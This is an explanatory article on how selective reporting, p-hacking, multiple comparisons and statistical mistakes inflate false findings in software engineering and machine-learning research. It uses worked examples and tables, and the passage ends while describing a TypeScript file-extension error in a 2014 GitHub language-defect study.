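# Selective reporting and statistical errors in software engineering and machine-learning research

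## How selective reporting and statistical errors produce false findings

Selective reporting means publishing only some of the settings, runs, comparisons or outcomes that researchers tried, and choosing them after seeing the results. A statistical error occurs when a researcher misapplies or misreads a calculation meant to distinguish a real effect from chance. The two often occur together, and both lead researchers to publish many effects that do not exist or are smaller than reported.

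The best-known evidence comes from psychology, where a large project repeated 100 published experiments. *"Bad Smells" in Software Analytics Papers* (Menzies and Shepperd, 2018) reports that 97% of the originals had statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, with effects about half the original size. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, since results from small studies vary widely around the true effect. Still, the gap was large enough to worry people in other fields, including software engineering and machine learning, where one more analysis or training run may take little effort and an author can try dozens of settings before writing the paper.

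### Two kinds of study

Software engineering researchers study how people make software and which tools and habits help them. Some of their work is experimental. For example, they might randomly assign programmers to work with or without a testing tool and compare how long each group takes to find a fault. Much of the rest involves analysing project records, such as code changes and bug reports. Menzies and Shepperd give the example of finding that certain coding styles are associated with more bugs, which a later experiment could test for causation. Such work has little theory behind it, and they warn that an analyst without strong prior beliefs may struggle to choose among millions of possibilities.

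A typical machine-learning paper proposes a new method and compares it with existing methods, called baselines. The comparison uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers train the model on training data, adjust ("tune") its settings, and measure its final performance on a test set, which is data held back from both training and tuning. Training involves random choices, so the same method scores differently from run to run. A number called the random seed fixes those choices.

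In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten writes that a paper proposing a new deep learning method usually tests it on a few well-known datasets and presents a table in which the new method performs best. Trosten read ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Five were the most cited, and five were chosen at random from the 200 most cited. None reported any measure of uncertainty or tested whether the improvement could be due to chance, though seven came with public code. The sample is small, only one person assessed it, and it stops in 2020, but a great many later researchers have cited these papers.

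### What a significant result means

Suppose 32 programmers take part in an experiment, 16 with a new debugging tool and 16 without. Completion times within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 minutes, and the group with the tool finishes 15 minutes sooner on average. This 15-minute difference is the effect size, which is distinct from whether the difference is statistically significant.

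The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. It is 20/√16 = 5 minutes for each group's mean and √(5² + 5²), or about 7 minutes, for the difference between the two means. The observed difference is therefore a little over two standard errors from zero.

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held. Here it is about 0.04. Researchers usually set a threshold of 0.05 in advance and call a result below it statistically significant. They may also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In this example the interval runs from about half a minute to 29 minutes, so although the result is significant, the tool might save almost no time or nearly half an hour.

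People very commonly misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the tool does nothing. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people who teach statistics. Confidence intervals reduced some of the mistakes, but error rates stayed high. The review also found surveys with wrong answer keys.

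The assumptions in the definition of a p-value are the important part for selective reporting. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that these assumptions cover much more than the shape of the data. One of them is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, a p-value may be small only because the researcher was looking for a small one.

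Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. If the tool truly saves 20 minutes, the experiment above has a power of about 0.78. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) simulated experiments in exactly these proportions. If the tool saves 10 minutes, power drops to a little under 0.30.

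An experiment with low power misses most real effects and exaggerates the ones it finds. With 16 programmers in each group, an observed difference must reach about 14 minutes to be significant, so a true saving of 10 minutes will be significant only if the experiment measures it as about 14 minutes or more. Some exaggeration remains at higher power. In Colquhoun's simulations with a power of 0.78, the significant results averaged 1.14 times the true effect.

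### How many significant results are wrong

The share of significant findings that are false differs from the 0.05 significance threshold, according to arithmetic of a kind that Jørgensen and co-authors have applied to software engineering experiments. Many readers take the threshold to mean that one significant finding in twenty is false.

If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses once each with a power of 0.30, and 300 of the hypotheses are true, the tests detect 90 of the true ones and miss 210. Of the 700 false ones, 5%, or 35, come out significant by chance. Of the 125 significant results, 35, or 28%, are therefore wrong.

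Now suppose that researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, and that this raises the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.20 while power stays the same. The 700 false hypotheses now produce 140 false positives, alongside the same 90 true positives, so 61% of the 230 significant findings are wrong.

| | Threshold respected | With analytic flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
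| True positives | 90 | 90 |
| False positives | 35 | 140 |
| Share of significant results that are wrong | 28% | 61% |

The simplifying assumption that power stays constant somewhat overstates the harm from flexibility, because a researcher who tries several analyses will also detect some true effects that the first analysis missed. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) accounts for this with a bias term, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but are published as one. The same *u* applies to true and false hypotheses. In the example, a *u* of about 0.16 raises the false-positive rate to 0.20 and power to 0.41. That gives 123 true positives and 140 false positives, so 53% of the findings are wrong.

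The share of significant results that are false also depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Colquhoun assumed that 10% were true and, with a power of 0.8, found that 36% of significant results were false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the calculation with a power of 0.30 and gets 60%. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* objects to the 10% assumption, noting that if 55% of hypotheses are true, only 5% of significant results are false at a power of 0.8. The objection is fair because nobody can observe the proportion of true hypotheses in software engineering or machine learning, so these percentages are illustrations, not estimates. Whatever the proportion, a practice that increases false positives by a larger factor than true positives makes the average finding less reliable.

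Studies with positive or statistically significant results are more likely to be published, which is called publication bias. In the first version of the example, 875 of the 1,000 tests gave negative results, meaning that researchers did not detect the effect they were looking for. (In machine learning, a negative result often means that a method did not work.) Where publication bias is strong, readers see the 125 positive results but few of the 875 negative ones.

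### Many tests, and two ways to correct for them

The calculation above assumed a single test of each hypothesis. Running many tests in one study, known as multiple comparisons, raises the chance of at least one false positive. If no effect exists, each of 20 independent tests has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. The chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives this chance as 14% for three tests and 40% for ten. Tests on the same programmers or projects are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, though seldom to 5%.

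A study can quickly reach twenty possible tests because each choice in the analysis multiplies the options. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, consider an experiment with three conditions, which could be no tool, an old tool and a new one. A researcher can compare all three, compare any two, or merge two and compare them with the third, which gives seven possible analyses. With three measures of success and two rules for discarding outliers, there are 42.

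P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant and reporting that one. The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis, if they chose it because of how the data looked and would have chosen a different test for different data.

Researchers who report all their tests can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number. With five tests, each p-value must be at or below 0.05/5 = 0.01. With 20, it must be at or below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive among 20 independent tests falls from 64% to just under 5%. The stricter threshold also reduces statistical power, so the tests miss more real effects.

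The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher declares significant. This is more lenient than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of having even one false positive. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.028, 0.30, 0.004, 0.045 and 0.022.

1. Sort them from smallest to largest: 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045, 0.30.
2. Give each its own threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
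3. Start from the largest p-value and work down until one is at or below its threshold. Here 0.30 fails against 0.05 and 0.045 fails against 0.04, but 0.028 passes against 0.03.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

The procedure keeps three results, including one with a p-value of 0.022, which exceeds its own threshold of 0.02 but is kept because a larger p-value met its threshold. Four results would count as significant without any correction, and only one with Bonferroni. According to *Bon-EV*, the procedure's guarantee holds when the test statistics are independent or positively correlated. Colquhoun generally prefers this procedure and thinks Bonferroni is arguably too harsh. The choice should depend on how much harm a false positive would do. A few are acceptable when a team is screening 200 code metrics for a closer look, but not when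 it is about to recommend one practice to the whole industry.

Both corrections work only if the researcher counts every test that was run. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, reports the three smallest p-values, and applies the Bonferroni correction to only those three. The threshold is then 0.0167, and the chance of at least one false positive is still about 29%, even though the paper reports a correction.

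### The best of several runs

The same selection can affect a machine-learning paper that reports no p-values. Suppose a method scores 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point across random seeds. If researchers run it ten times and report only the best run, they can expect a score of about 71.5, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 27 draws is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a company that privately tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score can expect about 72.

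When the method and the baseline both average 70, a reported gain of 1.5 or 2 points comes entirely from selecting the best of the ten runs. The average of those runs would have been a better estimate, with a standard error of only 0.3 points.

The inflation from reporting the best run grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from ten runs to 27 adds only half a standard deviation, and a lucky seed cannot explain a difference between methods that is many times the spread between runs. But where published gains are about as large as that spread, a best run is very weak evidence that one method is better. If the variants differ in quality, picking the top scorer is a sensible way to find a good model, but the winning score still overestimates that model's quality on average. Evaluating the winner again on new runs and new test data removes the excess.

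### Where in a study the choices arise

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists 44 practices that can undermine a reported result without amounting to fraud. It focuses mainly on testing language models on public benchmarks. The practices include contamination, where information from the test set leaks into training; cherry-picking, where authors choose the conditions that favour them; and misreporting. For psychology, Wicherts and colleagues list 34 choices, arranged by stage of the study. The table arranges examples from both fields the same way.

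| Stage | Study of how people make software | Comparison of machine-learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Measuring many outcomes without naming a main one | Choosing benchmarks that suit the new method; letting test items into the training data |
| Running | Checking the p-value as data come in and stopping once it falls below 0.05 | Tuning the new method at length and leaving the baselines at default settings |
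| Analysis | Trying several rules for outliers and keeping the one that gives significance | Switching to the metric, or the subset of tasks, on which the new method wins |
| Reporting | Leaving out experiments that "failed" | Reporting the best seed, with no measure of spread |

A choice made at one stage of a study often does little harm until it is combined with a choice at another. For example, measuring six outcomes is good practice if the paper reports all six. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) make this point about simulation studies in statistics, in which researchers compare methods on artificial data they generate themselves. They demonstrated the problem by deliberately cheating in such a study.

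The prediction method AINET adds an extra step to the elastic net, a standard form of regression that shrinks the weight of less useful variables. Its inventors expected no benefit from this step. When they tested AINET according to a plan written in advance, it performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than plain logistic regression. They then began making adjustments.

They changed the artificial data so that few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET then beat logistic regression in some conditions. The elastic net still did about as well as AINET, so they dropped it from the comparison, on the plausible grounds that one simpler method, one more flexible method and one of similar flexibility were enough. AINET still did not perform best in some of the remaining conditions, so they reported only those with few observed events per variable. They could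 justify this omission by citing journals' preference for concise papers or by saying that the method was meant for such data.

The resulting chart made a pointless method look like an advance, although every number in it was real. A reviewer might have asked for the missing elastic net, but could not have known that the data-generating recipe had changed halfway, because the change was visible only by comparison with the original plan. The demonstration shows that this is easy to do, but does not show how often it happens. Some evidence suggests that the results of real comparisons can be changed just as easily. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets,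 metric and way of averaging.

### Error, undisclosed choice and fraud

These three have different causes and leave different traces, and it is unfair as well as confusing to treat them as one.

An error is a mistake in the work, such as a test whose assumptions the data violate, a mislabelled column, or a p-value that does not match its test statistic. Researchers can disclose everything they did and still make errors. Errors are the easiest of the three to settle, because reanalysing the original data, if they are available, can often expose them.

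Every number in a paper may be correct even if the researchers made undisclosed choices, such as leaving out other outcomes, other seeds or a baseline that did too well. Reanalysing the published data may not reveal these choices, since the data do not include the omitted runs. *Big little lies* places such practices in a grey area between good practice and misconduct, and adds that researchers often do not fully understand their consequences. Pawel and colleagues also think malice is rare. People interpret ambiguous results in their own favour and are good at justifying decisions that suit them.

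Fraud requires intent and covers inventing data, altering them, or knowingly reporting results that did not occur. It can be hard to tell whether a single act is fraud or an undisclosed choice. Wicherts and colleagues describe an experimenter who fills in or corrects a participant's answers while knowing the participant's group. This may be falsification if it is deliberate, but not if the experimenter does it without awareness in a badly organised laboratory, although it can still bias the result considerably.

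Selective reporting, statistical errors and fraud can all mislead a reader who wants to know whether a tool works, but they call for different remedies. Statistical training reduces errors but does nothing about fraud, while requiring authors to list every run helps expose choices they had not thought worth mentioning. The distinction also matters for accusations, because the evidence in a published paper, such as a suspicious run of p-values just under 0.05, can rarely establish which of the three was responsible.

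### Exploration and confirmation

Exploring data is still legitimate. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand, while exploratory research searches for patterns and forms hypotheses from them. Without exploration, there would be few hypotheses worth confirming. Wicherts and colleagues observe that an open-ended study is virtually guaranteed to produce support for something interesting, which makes such studies worth doing but is also a good reason to distrust their first findings.

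HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been made beforehand, which hides that the study was exploratory. In the earlier example of 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive was 64%, but a researcher who claims to have predicted the one significant result makes that chance look like 5%. If the researcher instead discloses all 20 tests, readers can discount the result, and somebody can test that one hypothesis on new data, where it has only a 5% chance of passing if it is false.

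Researchers can show that they planned an analysis before seeing the data by pre-registering it, which means making a public, time-stamped record of their hypotheses and analysis plan. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers run the study, and in the full form of this process, acceptance does not depend on the result. Both practices allow any number of unplanned analyses, provided the researchers label them as unplanned.

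In machine learning, exploratory and confirmatory research are hard to separate because developing a method consists largely of trying variants to see what works. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most empirical work in the field is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. They also argue that trying variants largely invalidates significance tests run afterwards on the same comparison. Their position is somewhat at odds with that of Trosten, who counts the absence of such tests among the field's questionable practices.

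Both have a point, but about different claims. Trosten is right that a single number is not enough to show that a method beats a baseline on one particular benchmark, because authors also need to know how much scores vary between runs. But a p-value computed across the popular benchmark datasets, to show that the method is better at image recognition in general, lacks the sampling that its theory assumes, because nobody drew those datasets at random from a defined population of tasks. Herrmann and colleagues prefer neutral comparisons by people who know all the methods about equally well and invented none of them. They also regard exploration and confirmation as the ends of a continuum, with most work in between.

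Researchers can disclose their search without choosing a point on that continuum. If Pawel and colleagues had been serious about AINET, they could have published every step of their search and truthfully made the modest claim that AINET can beat logistic regression when few variables matter, one effect is non-linear and events are scarce, and that the ordinary elastic net does about as well.

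## Too many significant results in software engineering experiments

Controlled experiments with programmers and students are usually small, so their statistical power is low and significant results should be fairly rare. If significant results are common, either the effects are larger than researchers think or somebody is selecting which results get reported.

*Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues, 2016) examined a random sample of 150 experiments published between 2002 and 2013. Just over half of the tests were significant, about twice the share expected if neither researchers nor journals favoured positive results.

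### How many to expect

The expected share of significant results depends mainly on statistical power. Jørgensen (2015), in *Are most published research findings in empirical software engineering wrong*, puts the average power of the field's experiments at about 0.2, or 0.3 at best, citing a 2006 review by Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg. Baroudi and Orlikowski had already written about low power in the neighbouring field of management information systems in 1989.

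If power is 0.30 and half of all tested hypotheses are true, the expected share of significant results is 17.5% (15% true positives and 2.5% false positives), about a third of the observed share. The 2016 paper's "about twice" is a milder comparison and implies an expected share of roughly 25%. With a power of 0.30, about 80% of the hypotheses would have to be true to reach that share.

Nobody knows how many of the hypotheses are true, but the argument holds whatever the number. Even if all of them were true, the expected share of significant tests would only equal the average power, which is 30%. The argument depends much more on the assumption about power. Without any selection, 51% of tests would be expected to be significant only if the average power were at least 51%, or 97% if only half the hypotheses were true.

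Power could be that high only if true effects were large. Jørgensen cites a 2007 review by Kampenes and co-authors in which the median published effect was a correlation of about 0.3, conventionally a medium effect. He suspects the true figure is between 0.1 and 0.2, because small experiments tend to reach significance when they overestimate an effect. This correction partly assumes the selection of significant results that the comparison is supposed to detect, so 0.30 is a safer figure for power than 0.20. Tests with unsurprising positive results, such as experienced programmers outperforming novices, could also account for some of the excess, but probably not for most of it.

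### What share of the significant results are wrong

Jørgensen and colleagues built a model with two kinds of bias to estimate how many results are incorrect. Researcher bias is the share of non-significant tests that researchers turn into significant ones through flexible analysis, much like the *u* in Ioannidis's calculation. Publication bias is the share of the remaining non-significant tests that nobody publishes. In one example, they set researcher bias at 20% and publication bias at 40%, again with a power of 0.30 and half the hypotheses true.

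1. Before any bias, 1,000 tests give 150 true positives and 25 false positives.
2. Researcher bias makes 70 of the 350 missed effects significant, along with 95 of the 475 correct negatives.
3. Of the 660 tests that are still non-significant, 40% stay unpublished and 396 appear.
4. Readers see 736 tests, of which 340, or 46%, are significant. Of those 340, 120 are false positives.

That makes 35% of the significant results wrong. (The slide with this example has 32% because of an arithmetic error, but another slide in the same set has about 35%.) If we also count the 168 published tests that missed a real effect, 39% of all published results are incorrect. For a field where only 30% of hypotheses are true, Jørgensen estimates that about 45% of significant results are wrong.

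These estimates depend heavily on the mix of the two biases. Publication bias removes only non-significant results, so it makes significant results look more common without changing the share of them that are wrong. Researcher bias adds false positives. The table shows each bias acting alone, strong enough to make half of all published tests significant, with power at 0.30.

| Hypotheses that are true | Significant results that are wrong, publication bias only | Significant results that are wrong, researcher bias only |
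|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 42% |
| 30% | 28% | 64% |

The excess of significant results is therefore good evidence of selection, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how many findings are false. In a Norwegian article published by Simula, a research laboratory, Jørgensen estimated that up to a third of findings from experiments on IT development were wrong, but he added that several of his assumptions were uncertain.

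A small survey of researchers by Jørgensen and colleagues, also reported in the later paper *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (Romano, Fucci and colleagues, 2020), provides separate evidence of researcher bias. Of the respondents, 67% had reported tests of hypotheses formed after looking at the data, 55% had set or changed their rules for excluding data after seeing the effect on the results, and 69% had tried several measures or tests and reported only those with the strongest results. The survey cannot confirm the 20% in the worked case, because testing a late hypothesis is harmless if the paper discloses it, and a researcher who has done one of these things once may not do it in every fifth test.

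Jørgensen also demonstrated how easily selective reporting can produce significant results. He "tested" the hypothesis that people with longer names write more complex texts, using the first 20 publications that Google Scholar returned for "software engineering". The length of the first author's surname had a correlation of about 0.58 with each of two measures of complexity, and both p-values were below 0.01. He had tried several measures and kept two, settled on surnames after looking at the data, and dropped two papers. He could justify using surnames because some authors gave no first name, and dropping the two papers because they lacked a value for one of the measures.

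Jørgensen compared studies of methods for predicting the cost of a software project. Across all the studies, predictions by analogy with past projects were typically more accurate than regression. When he removed the studies in which researchers evaluated their own model, regression was more accurate. This reversal is what one would expect if researchers favoured their own methods, though they may also be better at using them.

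### Two samples with fewer significant results

Reyes, Dieste and colleagues (2020), in *Publication Bias*, reached the more encouraging conclusion that publication bias was not a strong influence at ESEM, a conference on empirical software engineering. Of 480 tests in 49 experiments published there between 2007 and 2016, 179 (37%) were significant, a rate they considered close to the average power of the field's experiments.

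That is too generous, because the share of significant tests should equal the average power only if every hypothesis is true, and 37% is above even Jørgensen's best case of 30%. If half the hypotheses were true, average power would have to be 0.69 to produce 37%. ESEM looks better than the field as a whole, but its results are still consistent with a good deal of selection.

One sign of it may be the use of one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. If the data lean in that direction, a one-tailed test generally halves the p-value, so 0.08 becomes 0.04. At ESEM, 66% of the one-tailed tests were significant, compared with 45% of the two-tailed ones. Researchers who choose a one-tailed test may have good reason to expect an effect, which would also raise the rate. However, in a survey of experimenters by Reyes and colleagues, about a fifth of those who answered the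 question said they had switched from a two-tailed to a one-tailed hypothesis, and half of these then got a significant result. Only 45 of the 403 people contacted took part.

*Problems with Statistical Practice in Human-Centric Software Engineering Experiments* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton, 2019) reviews 13 journal papers on families of experiments, in which researchers run several related experiments and pool the results. The papers covered 45 experiments with 1,303 participants. Of 130 hypothesis tests, 50 (38%) were significant, and Kitchenham and colleagues saw no evidence that any author had left out results. Researchers who intend to pool their experiments have a reason to report all of them, so these papers may omit fewer results than is usual.

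### Errors in the analyses

Complete reporting does not help if the analysis is wrong. In *Statistical Errors in Software Engineering Experiments*, Reyes, Dieste and colleagues (2018) looked for common mistakes in papers from the 2006 to 2015 editions of ICSE, the leading general conference in software engineering. They drew up a ten-question checklist from three books on statistical errors. Among 770 papers, they found 21 that were mainly about an experiment, and they added a random sample of 30, three per year, that used a short experiment to evaluate a new technique. Three researchers assessed each paper separately.

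| Problem | Papers mainly about an experiment | Short evaluations of a new technique |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit null hypothesis | 7 of 21 | 25 of 29 |
| No calculation of the required sample size | 21 of 21 | 29 of 30 |
| Test assumptions neither checked nor discussed | 7 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Multiple tests without reporting and correction | 15 of 17 | 8 of 9 |

The totals vary because some questions did not apply to every paper. Many of the short evaluations contained no statistical tests at all.

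Leaving out the null hypothesis does not change a p-value, but it does make it harder to tell which tests the researchers had planned. Researchers who skip the sample-size calculation may not notice that their experiment has little chance of detecting a real effect. Failing to correct for multiple tests is more serious because it produces false positives directly, and a typical experiment contains many tests. At ESEM, Reyes and colleagues put the average at 7.95 tests per experiment, although 480 tests in 49 experiments works out at 9.8.

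Statisticians disagree about whether researchers should check a statistical test's assumptions before using it. Researchers usually test whether the data follow a normal distribution and choose the main test accordingly. Kitchenham and colleagues describe three simulation studies of this practice. One recommended skipping the preliminary tests and using Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variances. Another found that preliminary tests did little harm but were unnecessary in large samples and too weak in small ones. The third favoured the usual practice. Researchers who skip the preliminary tests may therefore be following respectable advice.

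Reyes and colleagues blame the errors mainly on poor statistical training, and the uncorrected tests on exploratory work. They suspect that authors evaluating their own technique care more about making a convincing case for it than about statistical rigour. They admit that these explanations are somewhat speculative.

### When the same programmer is measured twice

Programmers differ greatly in speed and skill, so researchers often have each participant try both techniques and compare that person's results under each. In a crossover design, half the participants use technique A on a first task and technique B on a second, while the other half use them in the opposite order. Twelve of the 13 papers that Kitchenham and colleagues read used designs that measured the same people repeatedly. In eight of the 12, the authors analysed the measurements as if they came from separate groups.

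Suppose six programmers each complete one task without a debugging tool and a similar one with it. We ignore the order of the tasks to keep the example short.

| Programmer | Minutes without tool | Minutes with tool | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 2 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 6 | 140 | 130 | 10 |

The average saving is 8 minutes. A correct analysis uses the savings in the last column, which have a standard deviation of 3.4 minutes. The standard error is 3.4/√6, or about 1.4 minutes, so the average saving is 5.8 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 0.002.

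If the researcher treats the 12 times as coming from 12 different people, the standard error reflects the large differences between fast and slow programmers and rises to about 16.7 minutes. The same saving of 8 minutes is then about half a standard error from zero, with a p-value of about 0.64, and the researcher concludes that there is no evidence that the tool helps.

Kitchenham and colleagues warn that this mistake can also cause false positives, because the researcher counts observations instead of people. When six participants are counted as 12, a difference needs to be only 2.23 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the correct 2.57. In the example, though, the inflated standard error easily outweighs the lower threshold.

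False positives are more likely when the researcher uses the same 12 measurements to compare two kinds of people, such as novices and experts. A second measurement of a slow programmer mostly repeats the first, but the analysis counts it as independent evidence. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the false-positive rate in a large study of this kind rises from 5% to about 14%. Some of the papers included extra tests of participants' ability that a correct analysis of the crossover would have made unnecessary.

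### Power calculated after the experiment

Researchers should calculate power before an experiment to decide how many participants they need. In five of the 13 papers, the authors calculated it afterwards. People often do this by assuming that the effect they observed is the true one.

The resulting number is only the p-value in another form. In a two-tailed test with a large sample, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to a calculated power of about 0.50. A p-value of 0.01 gives 0.73, and one of 0.30 gives 0.18. Low post-hoc power therefore can't explain a non-significant result, because it only restates that the result was non-significant.

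Post-hoc power can be misleading when the result is significant. In the earlier example with 32 programmers, it would be a little over 0.5. But if the true saving is 10 minutes rather than the observed 15, the real power is a little under 0.30. Someone who repeats the experiment with another 32 programmers will then probably find no significant effect, and may wrongly conclude that the first result was false.

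The remedy is to decide in advance what size of effect would matter. The researcher in this example would need about 64 programmers in each group to have a power of 0.80 for detecting a saving of 10 minutes. By comparison, the median group in the more complicated crossover experiments that Kitchenham and colleagues reviewed had six people. Jørgensen advises researchers to cancel a study if they cannot recruit enough participants, partly because low power tempts them into questionable practices. That is sensible for a study meant to stand alone, but a small experiment can still contribute to a pooled estimate if the researchers report everything. Kitchenham and colleagues caution, however, that pooling several unreliable experiments may give an unreliable answer.

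### How researchers explain the bias

Romano and colleagues interviewed nine experienced experimenters from their own network. All nine could discuss threats to the validity of their experiments, but none mentioned researcher bias until the interviewer raised it. They then agreed that it probably affected the field, although they had no proof.

They suggested four causes. Reviewers tend to reject negative results. Researchers need publications, and doctoral students in particular may become attached to the idea they are testing. Reviewers also demand strong experimental results even when a paper's main contribution is a new idea. Finally, the field is young, and some people bias their results while sincerely believing they are not.

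Some of the interviewees' standards were rather loose. Several accepted hypotheses formed after seeing the data if researchers disclosed this, which is reasonable. But one thought the timing hardly matters if earlier work supports the hypothesis. That would permit HARKing, since a researcher can usually find some earlier work to support a result. The same interviewee thought that switching between equivalent tests made very little difference, except near the 0.05 threshold. That exception is important because so much in the field depends on crossing the threshold.

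The proposed remedies included registered reports, replication by other teams and having two people analyse the data independently. Romano and colleagues also asked about blind analysis, in which the analyst does not know which group received which treatment. In one experiment on test-driven development, where programmers write tests before code, the analysts saw the groups labelled only as A and B, and the productivity measure had a neutral name. Interviewees liked the idea but doubted that it would work within a small research group, where a student and supervisor both know what happened. Blind analysis also does not prevent bias that enters while the experiment is running.

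### Whether experts notice the mistakes

In *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017), de Oliveira Neto, Torkar and colleagues surveyed 5,196 papers from five journals between 2001 and 2015. They found more tests for normality after 2011, and more tests that do not require normal data. Researchers still rarely discussed whether their effects were large enough to matter in practice.

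A more recent and much more negative assessment, *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (Esposito, Robredo and colleagues, 2025), used a language model and keyword searches to screen about 27,000 papers published between 1994 and 2023. Roughly 90% showed no sign of checking how their data were distributed. About a tenth of those used parametric tests, which Esposito and colleagues regard as requiring normally distributed data.

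The 90% is not an error rate, because most of the papers tested no hypotheses, so many had no need for the check, and a keyword search misses checks that were made but not mentioned. Only about 9% of the papers used a parametric test without reporting a check, and even that may not be a mistake, since it is unsettled whether researchers should do preliminary testing.

Esposito and colleagues then held a workshop in which 33 specialists in empirical software engineering examined 30 published studies, 15 with adequate statistics and 15 without. They concluded that the specialists' performance raised serious concerns about the field's ability to spot mistakes and suggest corrections. If so, peer review offers little protection against such mistakes, which fits the errors Kitchenham and colleagues found in leading journals.

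However, the researchers' definition of inadequate statistics included using a parametric test without checking the distribution. A specialist who agreed with the advice to skip preliminary tests could have approved such a study and been marked wrong. A fairer examination would use mistakes that nobody defends, such as analysing a crossover experiment as if it had twice as many participants.

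## The dispute over programming languages and software defects on GitHub

There is little experimental evidence on whether some programming languages lead to more faults than others, because few companies would pay several experienced teams to write the same large application in different languages. Researchers can instead use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It keeps a log of the changes to millions of projects, which researchers can search for associations between a project's language and its history of bug fixes.

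In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) compared bug-fixing changes across 729 projects in 17 languages. They found that 11 of the languages had significantly more or fewer such changes than average. Five years later, another group reanalysed the data and found significant differences for only four of the 11. The original authors published a rebuttal, the critics answered it, and a third group then analysed the same data with different methods.

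### Counting bug fixes by keyword

A commit is one recorded change to a project's files, with a short message from the programmer. Ray and colleagues took the 50 most popular projects in each language, measured by stars from GitHub users, and dropped projects with fewer than 28 commits, which left about 1.58 million commits. They assigned each changed file to a language by its extension, so one project could count towards several languages.

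To find the bug fixes, they searched the messages for nine words: error, bug, fix, issue, mistake, incorrect, fault, defect and flaw. The search flagged about 566,000 commits, more than a third of the total. They chose this method over official bug reports to capture the problems developers meet while a project is under way, but acknowledged that it might overestimate the number of bugs.

The number of bug-fixing commits is only a rough guide to the number of bugs, because a team may leave bugs unfixed or fix one bug over several commits.

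### What the regression estimates

Large, busy projects have more bug fixes than small ones in any language, so Ray and colleagues had to adjust for a project's characteristics before comparing languages. They used negative binomial regression, which models counts that vary more widely than simpler methods allow. Each observation was one language in one project, and the model had this form:

log(expected bug-fixing commits) = constant + *b*₁ log(commits) + *b*₂ log(age) + *b*₃ log(size) + *b*₄ log(developers) + language coefficient

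Each language's coefficient compares that language with the weighted average of the whole dataset. The model uses the logarithm of the expected number of bug-fixing commits, so a coefficient of 0.15, as for C and PHP, multiplies that number by e^0.15, or about 1.16. This means 16% more bug-fixing commits than average. If a project in an average language would have 100 bug-fixing commits, the model predicts 116 for a C project with the same age, size, number of commits and number of developers. C++ had a coefficient of 0.23, which means 26% more than average.

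Ray and colleagues called the effect of language small because it explained less than 1% of the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. That figure is a little misleading. Projects with more commits have more of every kind, so the number of commits explains 96% of the deviance. Language explains about 16% of the rest, more than project age, size and number of developers combined. Many teams would care about a 16% or 26% difference in bug fixes if the language caused it.

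They also grouped the languages by type. Functional languages, in which programmers build software mainly by combining functions, had fewer bug fixes than the rest. Functional languages with static typing, which checks before a program runs that each piece of data is of the expected kind, did better than those without it. Many programmers already believed both findings.

### The TypeScript error and the 2017 revision

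TypeScript had by far the best result in the 2014 paper, with 35% fewer bug-fixing commits than average. According to Hillel Wayne's *This is How Science Happens*, the programmer Dan Luu noticed that the paper's three example TypeScript projects, including Bitcoin, were written in C++. Some C++ projects store translations of their menus and messages in files ending in .ts, which is also TypeScript's extension, and these files seldom need bug fixes.

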